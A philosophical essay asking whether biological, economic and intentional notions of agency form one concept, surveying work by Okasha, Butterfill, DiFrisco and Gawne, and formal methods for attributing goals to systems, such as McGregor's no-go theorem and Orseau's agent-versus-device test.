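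In economics, a rational agent is one whose choices maximise its utility. Utility is a number the economist assigns to each option so that the agent always picks the option with the highest number. In simple cases, the economist can do this as long as the agent's choices are consistent. For example, an agent that picks tea over coffee and coffee over juice must also pick tea over juice. The definition does not depend on what the agent thinks or feels, and researchers have tested whether rats, pigeons and even insects satisfy it.

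Philosophers of mind and action usually have in mind the intentional concept of agency, on which an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour. It is controversial how many animals qualify. Okasha describes work on scrub jays, which put off hiding food while other birds are watching and choose places the others can't see. The experimenters insist that only beliefs, desires and memories can explain this. Okasha thinks nobody in the debate would say the same of a bacterium's behaviour.

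The table applies the four concepts to the five cases. Some entries are Okasha's own verdicts, and the rest follow from his definitions. Dennett would object to the unqualified "no" in the last column.

| System | Does something | Senses and responds | Chooses consistently | Acts on beliefs and desires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Hardly: it has no options to choose between | No |
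| Bacterium seeking oxygen | Yes | Yes | Doubtful whether it chooses at all | No |
| Honeybee eating eggs | Yes | Yes, if it can tell workers' eggs from the queen's | Possibly: an experimenter could test it | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes: its move depends on its opponent's | Yes, if it always plays the move it scores highest | Disputed |
| Woman looking for her key | Yes | Yes | Often, but people can be inconsistent | Yes |

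Consistent choice and acting on desires can't be a weaker and a stronger degree of the same property, because either can occur without the other. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea still acts on her desires, though no utility function can represent her preferences. An insect might choose with perfect consistency and have no desires at all. So although Okasha puts the minimal and intentional concepts at opposite ends of a continuum, the columns don't all fit on a single scale with the thermostat near the bottom and the woman at the top.

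Okasha then asks which concept suits which reason for calling organisms agents. Sensing and responding comes closest to what people mean when they say organisms really are agents. But an immune system also senses and responds, so this can't be what makes a whole organism special. He suspects that what's missing is autonomy, which none of the four concepts captures. He also told Quanta Magazine that "agency" often seems to be "a fancy synonym" for an organism's ability to vary its responses, which biologists have always known about.

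Those who treat organisms only as if they were agents need one of the other concepts. Dennett borrows the intentional concept, explaining what a rat does by what it "knows" and "wants". The biologist Alan Grafen takes an approach closer to economics, describing an organism as using its traits as an instrument to maximise a quantity. Where relatives interact, this quantity is inclusive fitness, which also includes the organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction.

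This view is a problem for the argument that one concept covers both actual and as-if agency. A biologist who says that a bacterium is an agent, and that a honeybee behaves as if she were one, may be applying a weak concept literally and a demanding one figuratively. In that case, the biologist is using a different description for each organism, so "actual" and "as-if" do not mark two ways of meeting the same description.

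### Whether goal-directed processes form a natural kind

A defender of one concept could give up the word "agent" and say that goal-directedness unites the cases. The question is then whether goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a class whose members share a nature that explains what they do. Jadeite is a natural kind in this sense, but jade is not, because the word "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

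Okasha doubts that one concept covers all goal-directed processes, because they work in such different ways. Knowing how a salmon finds its way back to its home stream doesn't help explain how an injured salamander regrows a limb, although both processes reliably reach an end state despite disturbances. Lists of goal-directed processes also tend to include the working of engines and the writing of articles. He adds that biologists seldom use the term "goal-directed" but constantly use "function". He recognises that this is weaker evidence, since one can attribute a goal without using the word.

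The term "goal-directed" has more than one meaning. Mayr and Nagel would apply it to an insect's flight towards a light. Scientists who study animal minds reserve it for behaviour that comes from a mental representation of a goal. They use the same sort of insect behaviour as their example of what is not goal-directed, and contrast it with a rat working its way out of a maze. The two groups differ over how to define the term rather than over what insects do.

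Okasha suspects that people project goals onto the natural world, which would explain why they group the members of this class together even if the class has no shared nature. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, report experiments in which people judged statements such as that the Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from ultraviolet light. Some who rejected such statements when they had time to think accepted them when they had to answer within about three seconds. DiFrisco and Gawne also cite Heider and Simmel's film of moving shapes. But Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, points out that the film's viewers were partly right to see a purpose behind the movements, since the experimenters had designed them to suggest a story. The viewers' only mistake was attributing it to the shapes. A tendency to see too many goals doesn't show that the real ones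 have nothing in common.

Fulda addresses the variety of mechanisms more directly. A white blood cell pursues bacteria to protect the body rather than to feed, but the chase follows the same pattern as the cheetah's and the amoeba's. Fulda therefore compares agency to a universality class in physics, a group of systems that behave alike on a large scale although their parts differ. Belonging to such a class would be a kind of shared nature, even without a common mechanism.

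Certain magnets and fluids belong to one universality class, so a physicist who measures how the magnet behaves near its critical point can predict a number for the fluid. So far, studying the cheetah has not given us a comparable prediction about the amoeba. We can say that the amoeba would turn if its prey turned, but we used that fact to class it with the cheetah, so it is not a new prediction.

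### Two ways of explaining an action

Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that even actions that plainly have a purpose need two kinds of explanation. His example is Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Sarah loves lilies, and she also appreciates being given flowers of any sort. Either fact would justify buying lilies, so we can ask what makes one of them Ashwin's reason.

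Philosophers whom Butterfill calls Mentalists, such as Donald Davidson, say that whether Sarah's love of lilies is Ashwin's reason for buying them depends on his state of mind. It is his reason if he had it in mind when he acted. Teleologists, such as Ruth Millikan, say that the answer depends on the function of his action. In a simplified version of Millikan's account, gifts of lilies have cheered people up in the past because the recipients liked lilies, and this success explains why Ashwin buys them now. His action works in the normal way only if Sarah likes lilies, so her liking them is his reason, whether or not he thinks about reasons.

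Most philosophers treat these as rival theories of all action. Butterfill thinks each is right about some actions and wrong about others. His evidence against the Mentalist comes from the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. They let a rat learn that pressing a lever produced sugar solution, which it liked. They then made the rat ill so that it became averse to the solution, and withheld the solution until the rat recovered. When the rat returned to the lever, it pressed as vigorously as a rat that still liked sugar. Once some solution arrived, the rat avoided it and stopped pressing.

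If mere association controlled the pressing, the aversion should have weakened it from the start. It makes more sense to say that the rat was still trying to get sugar because it hadn't yet discovered that it no longer liked sugar, so the pressing was purposive. But Butterfill argues that a belief can settle what someone's reason is only if the person sees how the belief counts in favour of the action. Rats presumably can't think about reasons in this way, so the Mentalist's explanation is too demanding for them.

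Butterfill objects to the Teleologist with the example of Tom, who is driving Ayesha and overtakes recklessly to impress her, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom has a purpose, and he is irrational rather than misinformed. The Teleologist identifies reasons with the conditions under which an action normally succeeds, and these always favour the action. So the fact that Ayesha will be unimpressed can't be among Tom's reasons, and the Teleologist can't capture what is irrational about his driving.

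The Teleologist could reply that beliefs are supposed to steer actions, and that Tom's belief about Ayesha failed to do so, much as a valve can stick. That may well be what went wrong, but it doesn't explain why we criticise Tom for ignoring what he knew, when we don't criticise a valve for sticking. Butterfill concedes that someone may yet explain the rat's behaviour by association alone.

This counts less clearly against a single concept than Butterfill's conclusion suggests. He accepts a common standard for calling behaviour purposive: a system has a goal that various actions might serve, and having the goal normally produces whichever action is most appropriate. The rat meets this standard, and people usually do too. He has shown that "in order to get sugar" and "in order to impress Ayesha" call for different further questions. We ask what the rat's action normally achieves, but with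 Tom we also need to ask what he thought he was doing.

### Agency as a psychological concept

DiFrisco and Gawne go much further, arguing that agency is "a concept without a research program" for most of biology. They criticize the claim that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They attribute this view chiefly to the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh, who wrote a 2022 paper on agency together.

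DiFrisco and Gawne hold that there are two kinds of goal-directedness. When yeast or a fern tends towards an outcome that helps it survive and reproduce, this is adaptation, and natural selection explains it. People can also invent goals unrelated to fitness, such as the arbitrary aims of sports and games, but only because they have complex nervous systems. Beyond adaptation and cognition, DiFrisco and Gawne see no third kind of goal-directedness, common to yeast, ferns and mammals, for a concept of biological agency to describe.

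They illustrate this with the healing of a wound. Saying that a wound closes because the organism pursues the goal of healing doesn't help predict when healing will fail, whereas an account of the signalling molecules and feedback involved could. No one can test the claim that the organism "as a whole" directs the healing either, because an experimenter can't alter the whole without altering some of its parts.

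They also reject the idea that bacteria have the same agency as people, only less of it. Birds descend from wingless dinosaurs, but saying that those dinosaurs could fly to a lesser degree would explain nothing about the origin of flight. In their view, agency is a psychological concept that applies to humans and possibly to a few other animals with complex brains, and anyone who applies it to a bacterium is covertly crediting the bacterium with a mind.

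Sultan replied in Quanta Magazine that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood the proposal. She uses "agency" to mean the outcome of natural processes, without conscious desire or intention, and she thinks its presence in organisms can be tested. Ball accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error because they criticise agency as a rival to explanations by mechanism or selection, whereas he thinks it is a phenomenon that such explanations should account for. Photosynthesis is not an empty notion just because one can describe the same events as the absorption of light and the movement of electrons.

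Ball is most convincing about natural selection. The fact that hunger is adaptive explains why animals have it, but not how a body produces it or what a hungry animal will do next. Similarly, selection explains why foxes chase hares in general, but not why a particular fox lets a particular hare go, which may be because its cubs need attention or the chase looks hopeless. This is Mayr's distinction between ultimate and proximate causes again, since calling a trait an adaptation gives only its ultimate cause.

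But DiFrisco and Gawne use mechanisms to explain the half that selection doesn't, and the fox's decision has a mechanism in its brain. So showing that selection doesn't explain everything isn't enough to support a single concept of agency. The processes behind the fox's choice must also have enough in common with those in a bacterium to support a common theory, as the shared chemistry of photosynthesis does. Ball's comparison with photosynthesis describes what agency might turn out to be, but Quanta Magazine acknowledges that nothing like a proper theory of agency exists yet. The researcher Henry Potter hopes to start by finding ways to measure its different dimensions.

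The critics define psychology too narrowly in one respect. DiFrisco told the magazine that the claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable unless the organisms can report on their mental states. Dickinson and Balleine's rat could not report anything, but the experimenters found out what it was after by changing how much it valued the sugar. This result supports attributing goals to rats more than to yeast, so most of the critique still holds.

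Their comparison with flight is also less decisive than it looks. We know that the dinosaurs couldn't fly because we agree on what flying is, but we don't agree on what agency is. Ball complains that his opponents have excluded simple organisms by definition, and the same complaint applies to anyone who includes them by definition. To get further, we have to ask what people want to use the concept for.

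### What the concept is for

Biologists can explain adaptation with only as-if agents. Gardner (2019), an evolutionary biologist, defends this use in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, a review of Okasha's earlier book. He thinks it is more important for a scientific concept to be useful than philosophically tidy. Models of rabbit populations allow for fractions of a rabbit, and other models contain perfectly straight lines and masses with no size. Scientists accept that these things don't exist, provided the models lead to good predictions.

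Gardner explains that biologists often predict a trait by working out its optimum. A trait has an optimum only relative to a goal, so they have to specify an agent and what it is trying to maximise. They can then compare their predictions with the differences they find between individuals or species, without assuming that any real trait has reached its optimum. Gardner adds that people solve some logical problems much more easily when the problems are about agents with goals.

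The choice of agent matters because what is best for an individual may not be best for its group. But if the members of a group are clones, what is best for one is best for the other. A white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium could then be seen as an agent maximising its own inclusive fitness, or as just one part of the body's response to infection. Gardner regards both interpretations as equally valid because they lead to the same prediction.

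That attitude is sensible towards a predictive tool, but it would be strange towards interests. When a doctor has to decide whether to suppress a patient's immune system, no one would think to weigh the white blood cells' interests against the patient's. Two ways of identifying the agent can predict a trait equally well even if one is much better for deciding whose welfare matters.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, distinguish whether a thing is a candidate for having a goal from whether treating it as if it had one helps to explain it. To test whether something is a candidate, they imagine moving it to a random place in its normal environment. It passes if it can still maintain itself and reproduce. Most organisms pass, as do many cells and whole honeybee colonies, which beekeepers routinely move. A heart fails because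 a surgeon would have to reconnect it. Even so, "the heart is for pumping blood" is an excellent short explanation, and the full mechanical account would be much longer.

However, short explanations can mislead, because they leave things out and people may start to take them literally. One of Bourrat and Barron's examples is the worker honeybee. Biologists once believed that her role was to serve the queen and raise the queen's offspring, so they overlooked a more complicated situation in which the workers collectively control the queen. Saying "The bee wants the queen's offspring to survive" could mislead in the same way if it stopped biologists from asking what the workers gain by eating one another's eggs.

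An as-if agent is often sufficient for predicting or building something. An engineer who wants a robot to cross a room, for example, doesn't need to know whether the robot has a point of view. *Generative models of living development*, a 2026 article, notes that researchers in artificial life use "agent" for robots and programs that sense, act and learn. It recommends keeping this use distinct from "genuine" agency, which it ties to a first-person perspective and which behaviour alone cannot establish. Between these agents and genuine ones, it places systems that also maintain themselves and have norms and a history of their own.

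Responsibility requires more than acting on purpose. We blame Tom because he knew that his driving was reckless and pointless and did it anyway. It would be silly to blame a thermostat for overheating a room, or even the rat for pressing the lever on purpose. Blame seems to require something like Butterfill's actions done for reasons, in which the agent can recognise a consideration as counting for or against what it does. We can know that something behaves as an agent with a certain goal would without knowing whether it can recognise such considerations.

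Deciding whose interests count also requires a demanding concept of agency, though perhaps a different one, since a baby has interests long before anyone can hold it responsible. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues describe robust agency as involving the pursuit of goals through states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. They treat it as one possible basis for giving an AI system moral consideration, alongside consciousness, and argue that both possibilities deserve to be taken seriously. The ability to sense and respond would not be enough, since thermostats have that ability and we don't owe them moral consideration.

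### Several species of one genus

Someone who believes in a single concept of agency can accept nearly all of this, because different kinds of agent may still belong to one wider kind. Explaining how whales swim doesn't explain how bats fly, but both are mammals. Similarly, Mayr placed conscious human purposes and the swimming of bacteria in one category. Butterfill's two kinds of action are both purposive, and Ball thinks human intention is a special, particularly complex case of something much more widespread.

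This is a fair reply to anyone who argues from variety alone, but "mammal" is a useful category because it is informative. A zoologist who learns only that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal can expect it to be warm-blooded and to suckle its young. It is much harder to say what we would learn about an unfamiliar system if we were told only that it is an agent. If the genus includes everything that does something, it includes beating hearts, and we learn very little from membership. If it includes only what senses and responds, we learn that the system's behaviour will vary with its surroundings, but not whether its choices are consistent, whether it can recognise a reason or whether anything matters to it. To answer those questions, we would have to find out which species of agent it is, and it is unclear from the reply what the genus would add once we knew.

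## Whether every system can be described as if it had a goal

Calling something an agent is informative only if some things are not agents. Dennett excluded the lectern, which could be said to "want" to stay where it is, because people choose that desire to match behaviour they already know about. But he gave no general way to recognise desires chosen like this. McGregor and colleagues, who leave open what "true" agency requires, formalised a version of the intentional stance mathematically and found that every system can be described as if it had some goal.

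### A policy and an imagined environment

They imagine a theorist studying a robot built by someone else for an unknown purpose. At each step the robot receives one of a finite number of inputs and gives one of a finite number of outputs. An output may depend on earlier inputs but not on later ones. The theorist knows the robot's policy, the full rule for what it would do after every possible series of inputs. If the robot acts partly at random, the policy gives the chance of each output. This is more than anyone could learn by watching a real one, so any remaining doubt about the robot's goal isn't due to a lack of data.

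The theorist then imagines an environment that takes in the robot's outputs and sends back inputs. At each step, the environment may also produce a success signal that the robot never receives. McGregor and colleagues call this a teleo-environment. It represents what the theorist takes the robot to believe about its surroundings and to want. The theorist may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the robot if no other policy would be more likely than the robot's to produce at least one success in that environment.

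The woman looking for her key suits this rule well because she succeeds as soon as she gets hold of it. Her policy is optimal if no other way of searching would give her a better chance of doing so. The imagined environment can differ from the real one. If the key is under the sofa but she believes it is in her coat, the theorist should imagine an environment in which it is in the coat. A thermostat fits the rule less well because it has to keep a room warm rather than warm it once, and McGregor and colleagues suggest extending the framework to other kinds of goals.

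The rule only shows that an attribution is consistent with the behaviour. Many different environments usually satisfy it, and McGregor and colleagues count this in the framework's favour. If taking the intentional stance is a choice, as Dennett thought, there can also be choices about how to take it.

But consistency alone is too easy to achieve. In an environment where success is impossible, every policy has the same zero chance of success, so every policy is optimal. We can therefore consistently describe a stone as optimally pursuing an impossible goal, but this description doesn't help us predict what the stone will do.

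### Why every deterministic policy has a goal of its own

An obvious improvement is to require that the system's policy be the only optimal one. The goal then determines the behaviour completely, and the hopeless goal no longer qualifies. This requirement excludes systems whose policy is not deterministic, but it still admits every system whose policy is, meaning that the same series of inputs always leads to the same output.

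To prove this, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, construct a testing environment for any given deterministic policy. At each step, the environment produces a success with probability three in four, provided the system has so far done exactly what the policy prescribes. After any departure from the policy, it never produces a success again. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. A system with any other policy has some chance of departing from the prescribed one before the first success, and therefore of never succeeding.

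That chance can be very small. Suppose there are two possible inputs, and a policy differs from the prescribed one only in its tenth output, after one particular series of inputs. It will fail about twice in a billion attempts, so it is still worse than the prescribed policy, which never fails.

The chance of success at each step must be less than one. If success were certain at some point, nothing the system did afterwards would matter, so several policies would tie for best. Every input must also remain possible, or the system could plan any response to an input that never arrives.

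Random policies are never uniquely optimal. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to turn left is equivalent to a mixture of two robots, one that turns left and one that doesn't. Its chance of success is the average of theirs, so one of them must do at least as well.

McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". If an agent is anything that behaves optimally for some goal and some beliefs, the only feature a test for agency could look for in a system's behaviour is determinism, which even a broken clock has.

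### How the attributed beliefs change

We expect an agent's beliefs to change sensibly as it learns, so it would count against an attribution if it fitted the robot now but no sensible revision of it fitted a moment later. McGregor and colleagues prove that a sensible revision always exists for systems without limits on memory. If a policy is optimal for some environment, then after one more step the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment.

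The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, except that the system must update as if it had not yet succeeded, even though it cannot tell whether it has. Suppose a first step succeeds nine times in ten and leads to room X, and otherwise fails and leads to room Y, which looks the same. Pressing a red button brings a second success in X, and pressing a blue one brings a first success in Y. The system should press blue, even though it is very probably in X, because in X it has already succeeded and has nothing left to gain. An onlooker who only wanted to know which room it was would still put the chance of X at nine in ten. The beliefs that the theorist attributes to the system therefore depend partly on its goal, although one can restore ordinary updating by imagining an environment that never produces a second success.

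Memory limits can break this consistency. McGregor and colleagues use a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle from decision theory. A motorway has endless identical exits, and the driver needs the second one but cannot remember whether any have gone by. Always turning off and always driving on both fail, so the best the driver can do is toss a coin at each exit, which works one time in four. After passing the first exit, someone with properly updated beliefs would be certain to turn off at the next one, but the driver tosses the coin again. The best policy available at the start therefore doesn't match the updated beliefs.

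### Counting the goals

To illustrate what the theorem allows, consider a device that runs for three steps, reading "cold" or "warm" and switching a heater on or off at each step. Its first output comes before any reading, its second after one of two possible readings, and its third after one of four possible pairs of readings, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories after which it must act. (Its own earlier outputs add no histories, because in a deterministic device they follow from the readings.) With two choices after each history, there are 2^7 = 128 deterministic policies.

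One of these policies starts with the heater off, then switches it on after every cold reading and off after every warm one. Another starts with the heater on, switches it off after a cold reading and leaves it on after a warm one, and at the third step has it on only if the two readings differed. This second device has no obvious use, but we can still describe it as seeking a prize that it believes has a three in four chance of arriving after each output, as long as it has not yet departed from this policy. Following the policy throughout gives a 63/64 chance of the prize. Getting only the third output wrong lowers the chance to 15/16, and getting the first one wrong lowers it to zero. Each of the other 127 policies has a goal of the same kind.

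The weakness of these goals is plain when the device runs for longer. At ten steps there are 1,023 histories, so a table of the behaviour takes 1,023 bits. A goal of the form "do exactly this" has to contain the table, whereas "keep the room warm" is no longer at ten steps than at three. We can also predict more from the short goal. One run of the device shows only ten entries of the table, and a made-to-measure goal based on that run leaves the other 1,013 open. With the short goal and some facts about heaters, we can predict many of them.

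Requiring a short goal would exclude almost every policy. There are fewer than 2^101 descriptions of at most 100 bits, so fewer than one in 2^922 of the ten-step policies can have a goal that short. This applies the idea behind Dennett's "Real Patterns" to goals. But the goal also has to be shorter than the best mechanical rule, and the thermostat's rule, "on after cold, off after warm", is as short as its goal.

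### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

Perhaps goals are so easy to attribute only because theorists look only at behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* similarly criticises existing definitions, which infer agency from outward behaviour and so end up treating behaviour as the mark of agency. It recommends starting from the mechanisms instead.

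Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, had already proposed a definition that takes internal states into account. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent collects rewards in a world it can't fully see. Their definition assigns a belief about this world to each internal state of a machine. When an input changes the machine's state, the belief assigned to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input. The machine's output in each state must also be the best action given the belief assigned to that state.

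They show that such machines exist by building one from a decision problem with a known solution. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which changes by a fixed formula with each input. The machine gives one output when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. We can interpret the number as the machine's estimate of the chance that a hidden object is in the first of two conditions. Under that interpretation, the formula is Bayesian updating and the outputs are optimal.

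This requires more than a match with behaviour, but it still requires only consistency, and the hidden world doesn't have to exist. For any deterministic machine, we can imagine a hidden world whose state is always a copy of the machine's own state, and which rewards whatever output the machine gives in that state. The machine then has perfectly accurate beliefs about this world and always takes the best action. So the "prize for doing exactly this" still works when we take the machine's internal states into account. Biehl and Virgo say they chose consistency instead of Dennett's test of whether the agent description predicts better, so their definition doesn't rule out attributions that predict nothing.

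### Weighing an agent against a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, chose the predictive test. They call something a device if we describe it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by the goal it tries to achieve. We can describe any system in both ways, so they ask how probable each description is, given the behaviour. They start with even odds and use Bayes' rule to favour whichever description predicted the behaviour better.

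They illustrate the idea with a stone, a thermostat and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. The thermostat is again a borderline case. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves can play well without looking ahead at all, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description.

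In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description is a table that gives the triangle's next move in each of 24 situations, defined by its last move and what is now in front of it. In an agent description, the triangle wants one of the balloons and usually takes a best move towards it, but makes mistakes at some rate. The scores below measure how surprising the moves are under each description, so a lower score is better. A difference of 2.3 changes the odds by a factor of ten.

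| What the triangle does | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with a probability of 92% |
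| Heads for one balloon, then another, if agents can change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Takes the same path, if agents can't change goals | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |

This method avoids the no-go theorem. The list of goals does not include "do exactly this", and if someone added such a goal for every possible policy, each would have a tiny prior probability. A system that takes a clumsy route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent because the balloon is hard to reach by luck.

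The last two rows also show how to stop an observer from explaining every change of course by a new goal. Orseau and colleagues assign each change of goal a low probability, so a description can succeed with a few changes but not with constant ones.

But the same two rows show how much the conclusion depends on the observer's assumptions, because the triangle's path is identical in both. An observer who thinks agents can change their minds should conclude that the triangle is an agent, with odds of about 700 trillion to one, while an observer who thinks they can't should conclude that it is a device, with odds of about a trillion to one.

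The wall-follower is a less obvious example of this. Orseau and colleagues say that a simple rule explains its behavior better than a desire to avoid walls, though they grant that the second explanation is tempting. But the only agents they considered were ones that want balloons, so they did not test that explanation.

We might try to remove such choices by considering every rule and every goal that a computer program could express, and giving shorter programs more weight. Orseau and colleagues point out a difficulty. One of the programs for devices takes any goal and works out the best action, so any agent description can be turned into a device description that is longer by at most a fixed amount. This limits how much better the agent description can score. They suggest also counting how long a program takes to run, since working out the best action is slow. But the time for that calculation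 isn't counted against agent descriptions, so now everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose, for example, counting each bit of a goal's description twice. This is a sensible correction, but the choice of twice rather than three times isn't based on anything about the system under study.

In their 2025 proofs, McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents this way, even in principle. I would put their point more narrowly.

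Their theorem implies that a deterministic policy can always be described both as an agent and as a device, and that the two descriptions can predict the same outputs, in which case no further observation could distinguish them. Two people who disagree about a coin's bias will come to agree if they watch enough tosses, but two people who start with different weights for "agent" and "device" may never agree.

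### Measuring how well a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much assuming a goal helps to predict a system's behaviour, without deciding whether the system is an agent or a device. In their main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves to one side. A researcher first names a decision (which way the mouse moves) and an outcome (whether it gets the cheese). For each possible rate of success, the researcher finds the policy that achieves that rate but is otherwise as random as possible. These policies predict what more and less skilful cheese-seekers would do, with no further assumptions about them. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the mouse's actual behaviour than random guessing does.

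Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The policy that best predicts its moves does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to those moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as consistent.

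MacDermott and colleagues recognise that any such measure needs protection against goals tailored to fit the system's behaviour. Their measure lets the researcher exclude the system's own actions from the outcomes its goals can refer to. The heater then cannot be assigned the goal "produce exactly this series of switchings". If the researcher includes the actions and allows any goal about them, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as we would expect from the no-go theorem.

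The protection depends on the choice of outcomes. If a radiator is hot exactly when the switch is on, a goal about the radiator can explain the same behaviour as a goal about the switch. If goals are then measured for the radiator together with the thermometer reading, every fixed rule again scores the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score depends heavily on which variables are chosen, and treat the score as a measure of the evidence that those variables provide.

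One of their experiments also shows that a narrow goal can score higher than the true one. They computed the best policy for a player that has to cross a small grid to a goal area without being blown over a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four, the score for the true goal fell, since doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the player went to the nearest squares of the goal area and so looked as if it wanted only those.

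Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what happens when the maze contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can then affect whether it gets any, so it scores zero whether it searches every corner or wanders about. This is a problem because a woman can look for her key without knowing that it has fallen down a drain. One could measure her behaviour in the world as she believes it to be, but that requires knowing her beliefs first. McGregor and colleagues allow for her mistake by letting the theorist imagine an environment, but the theorist can then also imagine one that rewards a system for doing exactly what it does. Holding the environment fixed rules out many contrived goals but misses some real ones.

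Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures show how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. Their examples support the claim about fit better than the claim that no objective property is being measured. A map's accuracy also depends on what the mapmaker chose to show, but the mapmaker doesn't decide whether a given map fits the coastline.

### Asking for a change of behaviour

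Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond face the same problem in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) when they ask whether a group counts as one agent. They define an agent as something whose policy is a best response to its circumstances, given some utility function. Every system meets this definition if the utility function is constant, because every policy then yields the same utility. They observe that such a description makes neither false nor substantial predictions.

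They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy would differ under some change in how the world around it works. A thermostat with a fixed rule fails this test even though its output varies with its input, because if somebody rewired the heater so that "on" cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold. The woman passes, since she would stop searching her coat if she learned that it no longer had pockets. A chess program passes if changing the rules of chess would lead it, or the process that trains it, to a different way of playing.

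This condition excludes the stone and the lectern without relying on short descriptions. It doesn't exclude the constant utility function, because if a system's policy changes for any reason, such as rust, each of its policies is still a best response for something indifferent to every outcome. To get a substantial goal, we must also require that the policy changes in the direction that serves the goal.

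### Limits on memory and computing

McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't determine which attributions are better or more natural, and they suspect that bounded rationality, the study of decisions made with limited resources, could. Its appeal is that limits on resources can greatly reduce the number of possible policies. The heater device has 2^1023 possible policies over ten steps, but only eight if it can't count steps and remembers only the latest reading. Each policy then specifies just three outputs, one to start with, one after a cold reading and one after a warm reading.

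By themselves, though, such limits do not remove contrived goals. If a policy is the best of all policies for some environment, it is also the best of any smaller set that includes it, so each of the eight still has the prize tailored to it. Limits can even make more behaviours uniquely best for some goal. For example, tossing a coin is the only best policy for the absent-minded driver, though it never is for an unlimited agent.

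Changing a system's limits can help us identify its goal. If we give a chess program more computing time, it usually plays different and better moves. We would expect this if its goal were to win, but if its goal were to make exactly its earlier moves, we would have to say that it had started to fail. Similarly, if the driver gets a notepad and now takes the second exit every time, that supports the goal of leaving there over the goal of tossing coins. This evidence goes beyond the original policy, so the no-go theorem doesn't rule it out. However, we have to assume that the goal stays the same when the resources change, which may be hard to justify for a system we don't understand.

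### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's choices, however the definition is refined. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Applying each condition requires a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. For example, a walking stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. Whether something causes its own actions depends on which variables we include in the causal model. A system that follows a fixed rule counts as adaptive if any change in its output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

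For goals, they give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to twenty degrees, which one could describe as having that goal. One could also say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They cite an old result about inferring rewards from behaviour, which is that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does. We need a further principle to call some of these goals meaningful and others not, such as a preference for simple goals or for useful explanations.

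The methods of Orseau and of MacDermott support this, since each produces definite results only after somebody has chosen a list of goals or a set of outcomes. But Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice arbitrary. One choice can still be better than another, even if the facts don't force it on us. An observer who treated the rock as wanting to convince people would need a longer description than other observers and would predict nothing about rocks that they couldn't. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and mention predictive power as one possible principle. They also describe their argument as purely philosophical, with a formal definition of frames and a proof still to come.

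Their term suggests a comparison with physics, where speed depends on a frame of reference. Speed is still not a matter of opinion, because exact rules convert one observer's measurements into another's. Agency has no such rules yet. If one person treats the thermostat as an agent and another treats it as a device, we can identify the assumptions behind each view, but we can't calculate one view from the other. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as still to be found. It sets out two starting points, one that gives an agent a utility function and one that represents its goal as a probability distribution.

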